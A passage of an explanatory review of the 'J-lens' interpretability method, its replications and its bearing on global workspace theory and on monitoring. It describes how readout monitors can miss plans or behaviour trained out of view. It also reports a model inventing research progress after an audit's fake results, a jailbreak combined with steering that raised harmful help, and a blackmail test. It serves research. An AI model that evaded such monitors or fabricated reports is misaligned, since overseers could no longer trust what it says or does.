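| Two-hop question gets the swapped concept's answer | 60% | 52% |
| One swap changes answers to several questions | 40% | 42% |
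| Model names an injected concept | Most trials | Never |

The third row clearly shows the effect in Qwen, with 80 successes in 192 trials against Claude's 76, but the success rates are only about two points apart partly by luck. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that the 192 trials use 64 prompts three times each. The 95% interval for Qwen, 35% to 49%, treats every trial as independent. If the three trials on a prompt always had the same outcome, the interval would be about 30% to 54%.

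The two-hop result is harder to interpret. Qwen answers only 57 of the 90 questions correctly without any edit, which probably lowers the swap's success rate. Nanda also found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate on his own questions. He suspects that these questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs like France and Paris. The 52% success rate can't settle this, because it measures only whether the expected answer came out. The arithmetic swaps on Claude don't have this weakness, but none of these replications reproduces them.

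*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* extends the swap experiment to models that reuse their layers. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers 16 times. On Ouro, a swap held through the last three loops succeeded in 38% of trials, but a swap in the second loop alone succeeded in 21%, because later loops partly recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Swaps between countries worked best (33 of 48) and swaps between number words never worked, the same order as on Claude. Doubling the swap strength raised Claude's success rate from 40% to 53% but lowered Ouro's to 7%.

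#### Is the swap specific?

*JLence* swapped "France" for "China" and got China's capital, language, continent and currency on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It also applied the same edit to prompts about Germany, whose answers shouldn't change if the edit affects only France.

| Model | Effect on the question about Germany's capital |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Probability of "Berlin" falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
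| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "Beijing" stays near 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | "Beijing" becomes the likely answer, at 0.72 |

On Gemma 2 9B, the edit evidently replaces any European country with China. If the test had used only prompts about France, this would have looked like the strongest of the three replications. Anyone repeating the swap should include prompts about other European countries as a control.

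#### Swaps that come too late

A failed swap may also reflect the limits of the lens. *MicroLens* (2026) examines a prompt that asks for the opposite of "undue". Replacing "undue" with "rural" changes the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens reads both words as formatting tokens and the swap fails. Editing the word from layer 21 onwards has no effect because the relevant information has already passed to later tokens.

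For "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer works, because the J-lens first lists "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23. Copying a whole activation from another prompt doesn't depend on the lens, and it works at early layers. When the researchers copied the activation at "Japan" into a prompt about Russia, the answer changed to "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21, so the model was using information at those layers whether or not the lens could read it.

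#### Injected concepts

Claude named an injected concept in most trials. *Looped Transformers* injected 101 concepts into Qwen3.6-27B, and none ranked higher than 173rd. Huginn named none of 97, while Ouro's top answer was the injected concept 31% of the time. The paper links Ouro's success to its training, which required a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Such training may help, but it can't be necessary if Claude is a standard transformer, as the paper assumes.

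### Ablation and selectivity

Removing J-lens vectors from Qwen3.6-27B's activations lowers its accuracy, though less than on Claude. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* took 36 prompts that the model answered correctly and removed the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation. The model still answered 64% of them correctly, compared with 97% when the researchers removed the vectors of ten random words. On Claude, heavy ablation brought two-hop accuracy close to zero. The random words' vectors presumably made up much less of each activation, so the control has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

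Removing too little of an activation can give misleading results. In Ouro, removing one concept's vector in the second loop left all 42 answers intact, but removing ten vectors there left only six answers intact. The later loops could restore a single missing direction but not the larger part of the activation removed with ten vectors.

The claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space has replicated least well. *JLence* repeated the Spanish passage experiment, and the swap changed the models' answer about the passage's language from Spanish to French, as it had on Claude. But the swap also made the models continue the passage in French. On Gemma 2 9B, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100% to 24%. On Claude, the researchers edited only the question's tokens, so an edit that also covers the passage or the continuation would be a stricter test.

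The repository's ablations weren't selective either. They compared removing a fixed set of 40 directions that summarise the J-lens vectors with removing 40 random directions, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Removed | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in automatic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% |

Reasoning suffered about equally either way. This experiment differs from Anthropic's, which removes different vectors at each position depending on which are active there. On the Qwen models, *JLence* also chose the vectors separately for each position, and the models could still reason.

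*Looped Transformers* reports a perfect selectivity score for Qwen3.6-27B on the language task. The score compares how often the language's name appears in the readout when the question makes it relevant and when it doesn't. This is a different kind of selectivity from the one found on Claude, where the name appeared about equally often in both cases but the swap had selective effects. The line-length experiment mostly failed on Qwen. Even when the prompt asked for the count, it was readable in only 9% of cases.

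### Who did what to whom

The Anthropic researchers left open whether J-space records how concepts relate to each other. For example, a model scheming against its user and a user scheming against the model involve the same concepts, but a monitor should flag only the first. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote sets of sentences in which the same person, such as a doctor, either acts or is acted on, and varied the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the role.

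A linear probe on the full activation identified the role almost perfectly. On the J-space component it did little better than chance, and worse than on a random subspace of the same rank. The comparison with the random subspace may be somewhat unfair, because that subspace is the same for every sentence, whereas gradient pursuit and similar methods pick different vectors for different words, which makes it harder for a probe to generalise to people it hasn't seen. The researchers also tried more flexible probes, to rule out a weak probe as the cause of a negative result.

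Dawlah and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions. This specifically damaged the ability to track roles in Gemma 3 27B but not in the other two models. They edited only one layer, so later layers may have restored the missing information. Even so, the probe results are a problem for monitoring, because a reader can't tell from a list containing "user", "model" and "deceive" who is deceiving whom.

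### Does model size explain the differences?

*JLence* attributes its failure to find selectivity to the size of its models. Size probably matters for some results. For instance, the logit lens matched or outperformed the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the J-lens did better only on the larger models.

Other results don't follow model size. The control with Germany failed at 1.5 billion parameters, held at 7 billion and failed again at 9 billion. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, reported swapped concepts in 98% of trials, well above Qwen3.6-27B. Ouro, with 2.6 billion, was the only one of the three to name injected concepts. These models also differ in architecture and training, so the results don't isolate the effect of size. Repeating the language swap with the same edit on several sizes from one model family would test that effect much better.

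Nanda's group needed only four texts and about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors to fit a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, so compute isn't the main obstacle to replication. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, but the group didn't check it thoroughly.

None of these replications tests Anthropic's findings on whether MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors, whether particular attention heads relay them, or whether ablation changes descriptions of experience. None repeats the full set of fourteen tasks or the training on reflections.

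### Using the lens to study something else

Some later papers assume the lens works and use it to label their findings. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* examines Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. For each language, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation when it plays a character from its average activation when it answers as an ordinary assistant. The cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the English one ranges from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, whereas two separate English extractions have a similarity of 0.969. Languages with less text on the web tend to be further from English.

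The differences affect the model's behavior. When the researchers used a prompt designed to bypass safety training and steered the model away from the assistant role, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own direction than with the English direction.

None of these measurements uses the J-lens, so they would hold even if every readout were wrong. The researchers use the lens to describe what the directions represent. Gradient pursuit selected "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. They take this as a sign that most of the directions still encode the assistant. "Recommendations" fits, but few people would guess "assistant" from "subsidies". The word matters more for Chinese, where the researchers cite "adherence" to support the idea that the Chinese persona involves more rule-following.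 One word is weak evidence for that, and testing whether the model follows rules more strictly in Chinese would be more convincing.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses J-lens vectors to compare language models with vision models, and finds that their geometries approximately match after a rotation. This doesn't show that readouts are accurate, because two models' vectors could be arranged alike even if readouts were often wrong about the intermediate step. In the work on U-Space and on the model that marks suspected tests with a section sign, by contrast, researchers compared readings with an outcome, such as a wrong answer or the sign itself.

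Nanda and his colleagues unexpectedly found Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" in the readouts when Qwen3.6-27B processed puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry without context. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for these phrases. The tokens appeared less often when extra text made the meaning clear. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or keep to a rhyme. For example, the steered model answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. However, the group chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent in their readouts, and removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect. The finding is therefore promising but does not establish a mechanism. The group might have missed it if Qwen's vocabulary had been only English.

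## When a readout may be called a thought

When Qwen3.6-27B reads a pun and its readout contains the Chinese phrase for "what does it mean", it is tempting to say that the model is wondering about the sentence. That description combines several claims that need different evidence. For the spider prompt, they are, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
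| --- | --- | --- |
| A lens can decode "spider" from the activation | A high rank on many such prompts, well above chance | "Spider" ranks as high on unrelated prompts |
| The direction stands for spiders | It responds to spiders however the text describes them | It responds as strongly to silk or flies |
| The model uses it | Changing it changes the answer as the concept predicts | The change has no effect, or the same effect as any other edit |
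| It is privileged over other encodings of "spider" | It works better than they do in a fair comparison | Another encoding works as well without it |
| The readable directions together form a global workspace | They share mechanisms and compete for limited room | Different kinds of concept depend on separate mechanisms |
| If "spider" is missing, the model isn't representing a spider | The lens finds nearly every known case | The model uses the concept while the word is absent |

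Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. A readout alone directly supports only the claim that a lens can decode the word.

### Does the word mean what it seems to mean?

In one of Anthropic's audits, an auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens readout within the fake results consisted mostly of words such as "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison".

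The researchers conclude that the model had recognised a prompt injection, which is an attempt to manipulate a model through text it receives from a tool or website. Nanda was very impressed, because he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading. "Injection" is hard to explain as an association with news about a research team, but "fraud" and "false" are easier to explain that way, since the text accuses a company of misconduct. Applying the lens to a genuine article with similar accusations would show which of these words appear because the article is fabricated.

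Researchers who train probes have long faced a similar problem, because a powerful probe can learn the labels itself instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word an arbitrary label, such as 17 for every occurrence of "spider", and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can only succeed by memorising these labels. The measure of interest is the difference between the two scores:

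$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task is less convincing than one that scores 90% and 60%.

The J-lens is fitted without labels, so it can't memorise them. But a researcher who tries many word lists and keeps the best one can get a good score by luck. This is a concern with the 22 readouts in Donnelly and colleagues' study of the section sign. If 22 useless word lists had independent, normally distributed errors, the best would score about 1.9 standard deviations above chance on average. Random word lists can therefore serve as the J-lens's equivalent of a control task.

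Another standard check is to randomise the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied methods that map the pixels an image classifier supposedly relies on. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced similar maps, so those maps can't explain what the classifier has learned.

This check could take two forms for the J-lens. The first is to randomise the layers before the activation, which would destroy the computation that infers the spider. If the original lens still returned "spider", the readout would have to come from the word's resemblance to words in the prompt, such as "webs". The second is to randomise the layers after the activation and refit the lens, which would test whether the readout depends on what those layers have learned.

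Anthropic's controls with random and rotated directions leave the trained weights in place, so they don't test whether a readout depends on those weights. Its comparison of a baseline with a model organism that has a hidden objective comes closer to testing this, because "reward" appeared only in the model organism's readouts.

Even a word that passes these checks may not correspond to a single concept. The AI consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long discuss this in their commentary in Dehaene and colleagues. A vocabulary can contain separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG", "dog" and the French "chien", although a model may need only one general concept of a dog. The model may also have concepts without a token of their own, such as a sheepdog, or a dog that acts rather than one that is acted on.

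To show that a J-lens vector stands for a concept, researchers need to vary the wording and check for unwanted effects. In one of Anthropic's examples, the lens read out a protein's biological function when the prompt gave only its amino acid sequence, which is good evidence that the lens can go beyond word association. An unwanted effect appeared in Gemma 2 9B, where swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing.

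A blind test, in which people match readouts to prompts, would guard against hindsight. With four prompts to choose from, someone guessing would match 10 of 40 readouts correctly on average, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time. The prompts would have to be similar, such as four questions about the legs of different animals. Otherwise, success would only show that the lens detects topics. Anthropic's test with an automated investigator wasn't blind in this sense, because the investigator had the transcripts as well as the readouts.

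### Does the model use it, and is this copy special?

The swap from "spider" to "ant" is the right kind of evidence that a model uses a concept, because general damage to the model wouldn't make it answer "6". Experiments in which the model writes a long response are harder to interpret. Nanda points out that the ablation in the blackmail test may work partly through the writing, because a model that never writes that the situation is a test has less reason to treat it as one. He still expects the ablation to have some real effect. Forbidding the same words in the output without changing any activations would show how much of the effect comes from the writing.

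Showing that J-lens vectors are privileged requires comparing them with other encodings of the same concept. The usual standard is a matched-norm intervention, in which all edits to the activation have the same length. The Anthropic researchers used such edits in several experiments. In some of these, they split a concept's vector into two parts and found that the J-space part had much more effect than the rest.

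Comparing edits of equal length is unfair if later layers amplify one edit's direction more than another's, as in the earlier example with 100 dimensions. One could instead scale the edits until they disturb unrelated predictions equally, then compare how often each produces the one answer that fits the new concept. J-lens vectors would no longer be privileged if another encoding did as well while the concept's J-space coordinates were held at zero.

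Agreement with a different method can also support a reading. Some methods describe an activation in sentences, either by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model for a description or by training another model to write one. Natural-language autoencoders also reconstruct the activation from the text. The Anthropic researchers say that these methods can express relationships the J-lens can't, but that they need more compute and are more likely to produce false details.

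Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Two methods that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but as much as 20% of the time if the same feature of the activations misleads both. Nanda expects some correlation between the J-lens and natural-language autoencoders because both rely on how the model's embedding space is organised, but he still counts their agreement as some corroboration. The agreement is more convincing for the arithmetic problem because the researchers found similar depths by averaging and patching whole activations, without any decoder.

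A monitor also needs a false-alarm rate. The relevant rule is

$$\text{odds after the word appears} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

Suppose a model considers blackmail in one transcript out of 100, and "leverage" appears in the readout for 90% of those transcripts and 10% of the others. Seeing "leverage" raises the odds that the model considered blackmail from 1:99 to 1:11, so it did so in only one of every 12 transcripts where the word appears.

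The wrong numbers in the line-length readouts and the results for the evaluation-awareness score suggest that false positives are a serious problem. Nanda expects many of them and wants more data on how often they occur. He would use the lens mainly to generate hypotheses about strange behavior. If a readout suggested that a model had silently recognised an evaluation, he would raise his estimate of the probability that this had happened by "a moderate amount".

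### Global workspace theory

The claim in the title of Anthropic's paper goes well beyond individual concepts. Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how the brain makes information conscious. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. People can then talk about it because the processors for speech also receive it.

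Dehaene and Naccache, together with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed a version of the theory based on neurons with long-range connections. It makes two predictions that matter for language models:

- **Ignition:** About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or dies away. A stimulus right at the threshold of awareness can do either on different occasions.
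- **Limited capacity:** Information competes to enter the workspace. People who concentrate on one thing can therefore fail to notice something as obvious as a person in a gorilla suit.

The theory concerns access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, in 1995. The Anthropic researchers claim to have found something like access consciousness, but they "take no position" on how it relates to subjective experience.

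Their argument is that they searched for representations using only one property of conscious thoughts, that the model can report them, and then found that the same representations had four other properties of conscious thoughts.

| Property | In people | An example from Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | They can put the thought into words | Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes which sport the model names |
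| Deliberate control | They can keep it in mind during another task | "Orange" appears while the model copies an unrelated sentence |
| Reasoning | One thought leads to the next | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs |
| Flexible use | The same thought serves many purposes | One swap changes a country's capital, language and continent |
| Selectivity | Most processing stays unconscious | A swap changes the language the model names but not the one it writes |

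The researchers add three structural similarities: the readable content occupies a middle band of layers, its capacity is limited, and other parts of the model amplify and relay it. The model's ability to report this content follows almost directly from how the lens is defined, and the lens's preference for influential directions may explain some of the amplification. The argument therefore depends mainly on three other properties (reasoning, flexible use and selectivity) that the definition doesn't guarantee.

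They don't claim that a language model has the whole architecture the theory describes. They haven't found separate specialised modules, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers. Attention also gives it access to earlier activations without loss, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. A transformer therefore doesn't need to keep a thought active to use it later.

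To reason for longer than its layers allow, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The researchers suggest that this loop might count as part of the workspace. If so, that part has a narrow bottleneck, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activation behind it consists of thousands of numbers.

### Where the commentators disagree

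Anthropic invited three groups to comment. They agree that the lens has found something important, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Question | Dehaene and Naccache | Butlin and colleagues | Nanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do some representations have a special role? | Yes | Yes, the evidence is strong | Yes, the model has a working memory |
| Do they form a global workspace? | They are a close analog with notable differences | The name is acceptable, but the evidence isn't conclusive | No strong opinion |
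| Does the model have subjective experience? | They doubt that this is a separate question | Highly uncertain, though somewhat more likely than before | The paper hardly changed his view |

Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They say a conscious machine needs a workspace and the ability to monitor itself. They think that J-space meets the first requirement, and they see early signs of the second in readouts such as "damn" after a failure to suppress a thought. But they stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and so probably lacks a continuous sense of self.

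Butlin and colleagues distinguish three possibilities that the word "workspace" could refer to. A model might have a privileged set of accessible representations, each becoming accessible in its own way. These representations might instead form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. Or the stream might also connect specialised modules, as global workspace theory describes. Butlin and colleagues accept that there is a privileged set and see signs of a unified stream, but not enough to be sure.

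A model might use one mechanism for the concepts it needs in arithmetic and another for those it needs in creative writing. The J-lens could find both because both promote words, even if they had nothing else in common. The attention heads that relay J-lens vectors are some evidence for a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues note that Anthropic reports average scores. A head that relays half the vectors with strength 2 and ignores the rest has the same average as one that relays them all with strength 1.

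Nanda thinks the existence of a working memory, which he calls a cognitive space, is the most interesting result and doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. If a model works out an answer in several steps within a single pass, it has to store the intermediate results in the residual stream, because that is the only connection between its layers. If many parts of the model read and write the same concept, it is efficient for them to use the same direction. He is less convinced by the paper's more detailed claims about structure, which may have other explanations or may not hold for other models.

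### Would next-token training produce this anyway?

A deflationary explanation is that training a model to predict words produces directions that correspond to words, and the J-lens selects the most influential of them. These directions would look like a workspace whether or not the model had one. Ostrow and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports the part about selection.

Nanda suggests how training could produce the correspondence with words. The different parts of a model have to use the same direction for "basketball", but it doesn't matter much which one. Each training example pushes them towards a somewhat arbitrary direction. In some contexts the model just has to output "basketball", so the pushes also tend to have a small component along the direction that produces the word. Over many examples, the arbitrary components cancel and the shared component accumulates.

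A weak but consistent bias toward the output direction can determine where the concept ends up. For example, 10,000 pushes of length one in random directions add up to a length of only about 100. If each push also has a component of 0.05 along a shared direction, those components add up to 500.

The Anthropic researchers propose a similar explanation for why J-space consists of words. Since a model can act only by producing tokens, a format close to its vocabulary is convenient for later layers. The deflationary view is therefore compatible with their findings, and they accept much of it. This view explains why an intermediate step such as "spider" would have a word-like direction that the lens would find, but it doesn't explain as easily why a line's length appears in the readout only when a question requires it.

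Even if the structure has an ordinary origin, it could still be a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and language models may have arrived at the same solution because it is useful for flexible processing. Whether the word-like directions work together as one system remains in dispute, and Butlin and colleagues want more evidence on this point.

### Experiments that could decide

Dehaene and Naccache proposed several tests based on research with people. Ignition, the best-known prediction, may be the least useful for telling the two views apart. Anthropic's experiment with blended country names found that activations switch abruptly between two interpretations, but that could happen simply because the computations in later layers depend on which country the text is about. Competition is more specific to a workspace. The theory predicts that holding one concept in mind should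 make it harder for an unrelated one to enter. The results from Claude are mixed, since a sum interfered with another concept but two simple concepts hardly interfered with each other.

Another test adapts trace conditioning, in which people or animals learn that one stimulus predicts another. This learning can occur without awareness if the stimuli overlap in time, but requires awareness if they are separated by a second or two. In the version for language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end, with a variable number of other words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing J-space content impairs the model's prediction of the last word when other words separate the pair, but not when the two are adjacent.

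They consider this very promising, but the comparison with people is imperfect. A transformer can retrieve "violin" through attention, so it doesn't have to keep the word active across the gap. Longer gaps may also just be harder, in which case any sufficiently large edit would affect them first. Comparing the J-space edit with one outside J-space that does the same damage to the adjacent case would show whether the effect on longer gaps is specific to J-space.

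The local–global test uses sequences such as AAAAB. The final B is surprising after four A's, but someone who has heard the whole sequence many times expects it. In people, the response to the local surprise persists even in sleep and coma, while recognising the overall pattern depends on consciousness. A language model may not need a workspace for either, because Elhage and colleagues found attention heads in very small models that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the previous time. So if removing J-space did not stop the model from recognising the overall pattern, that would be weak evidence against a workspace.

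A more direct test of a unified system would look for shared mechanisms:

1. Find the attention heads and neurons that the model needs to use one kind of readable concept, such as intermediate results in arithmetic.
2. Disable them and repeat the swaps with other kinds, such as countries or planned rhymes.
3. Compare the result with disabling equally important components that handle something else.

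If all the swaps failed together, the readable concepts would depend on the same mechanism. If only the arithmetic swaps failed, the concepts would look more like separate representations that happen to correspond to words.

Researchers could test whether next-token training is enough to produce the structure by training two small models on artificial text with the same vocabulary. One model's text would include many kinds of question that use each inferred concept, and the other's would include only one kind. Nanda expects that a concept used by a single circuit may not need the shared direction. If he is right, swaps along J-lens vectors should work much better in the first model. If they worked equally well in both, word-like directions would come from next-token training in general rather than from flexible use.

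None of these experiments would settle whether a model has subjective experience. If every result were positive, Dehaene and Naccache could count the results as evidence of some degree of consciousness, while someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells would not. Butlin and colleagues explain why brain research may not resolve this disagreement. Global workspace theory comes from comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, so it can miss conditions present in both. Similarly, comparing a lit lamp with an unlit one in the same house reveals the switch but not the power supply.

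The content of a readout doesn't help determine whether a model has experiences either. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", "thoughts" and "consciousness" appeared near the top of the readout. The prompt asked for introspection, so these words would be expected whether or not the model experienced anything.

### What an empty readout means

Butlin and colleagues distinguish J-space from W-space, their name for a model's hypothetical true global workspace. Even if W-space exists, J-space may miss some of its contents and include things that don't belong to it. A word's absence from the J-lens readout is therefore much weaker evidence about the workspace than its presence.

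Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents a concept. If it does, the lens returns the right word half the time, and if it doesn't, the word appears 1% of the time. Seeing the word raises the probability to 98%, but not seeing it lowers the probability only to 34%. For the word's absence to lower the probability to 5%, the lens would have to return the word in 95% of the cases where the concept is present.

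The hit rate may be low partly because some concepts have no single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" has none, so a reader has to notice "prompt" and "injection" and connect them. Nanda gives the example of models that split numbers into digits, which probably have a direction for twenty-two but no single token for it. The Anthropic researchers add that some abstract concepts may be spread so thinly over many tokens that none stands out.

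A readout can also contain all the right words and still leave out the thought, because a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the three are related. Dawlah and colleagues' results on who acts on whom suggest that the J-space component contains little information about such relations. A monitor that relies on the lens to display a plan may therefore never detect one.

The model can also use information that doesn't pass through J-space. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right width while its readout contained no numbers, so a word can be missing from the readout even when the model has the information. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a related finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that models store facts about a person in different formats depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person or mentioned them earlier. The models could answer explicit questions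 only from the format for the current person, although the other format contained the same facts.

For these reasons, the Anthropic researchers don't claim that monitoring J-space is sufficient to detect misaligned behavior. They are particularly concerned about behavior that has become automatic through repeated reinforcement in training. A model might represent the deception in a readable form the first few times it cheats on a task, but might not need to after thousands of rewarded attempts. The lens would then work less well the more practised the misbehavior was.

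Researchers can make an empty readout more informative by measuring how often the lens detects content they know is present. A model organism that hides a goal could serve as a test case if other evidence confirms when it is acting on that goal. The test cases need to resemble the case under investigation, because a lens that reliably detects concepts such as spiders and countries may still miss a plan. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurement after further training, especially if developers had rewarded the model for keeping suspicious words out of its readouts, since such training could remove the words without removing the behavior.
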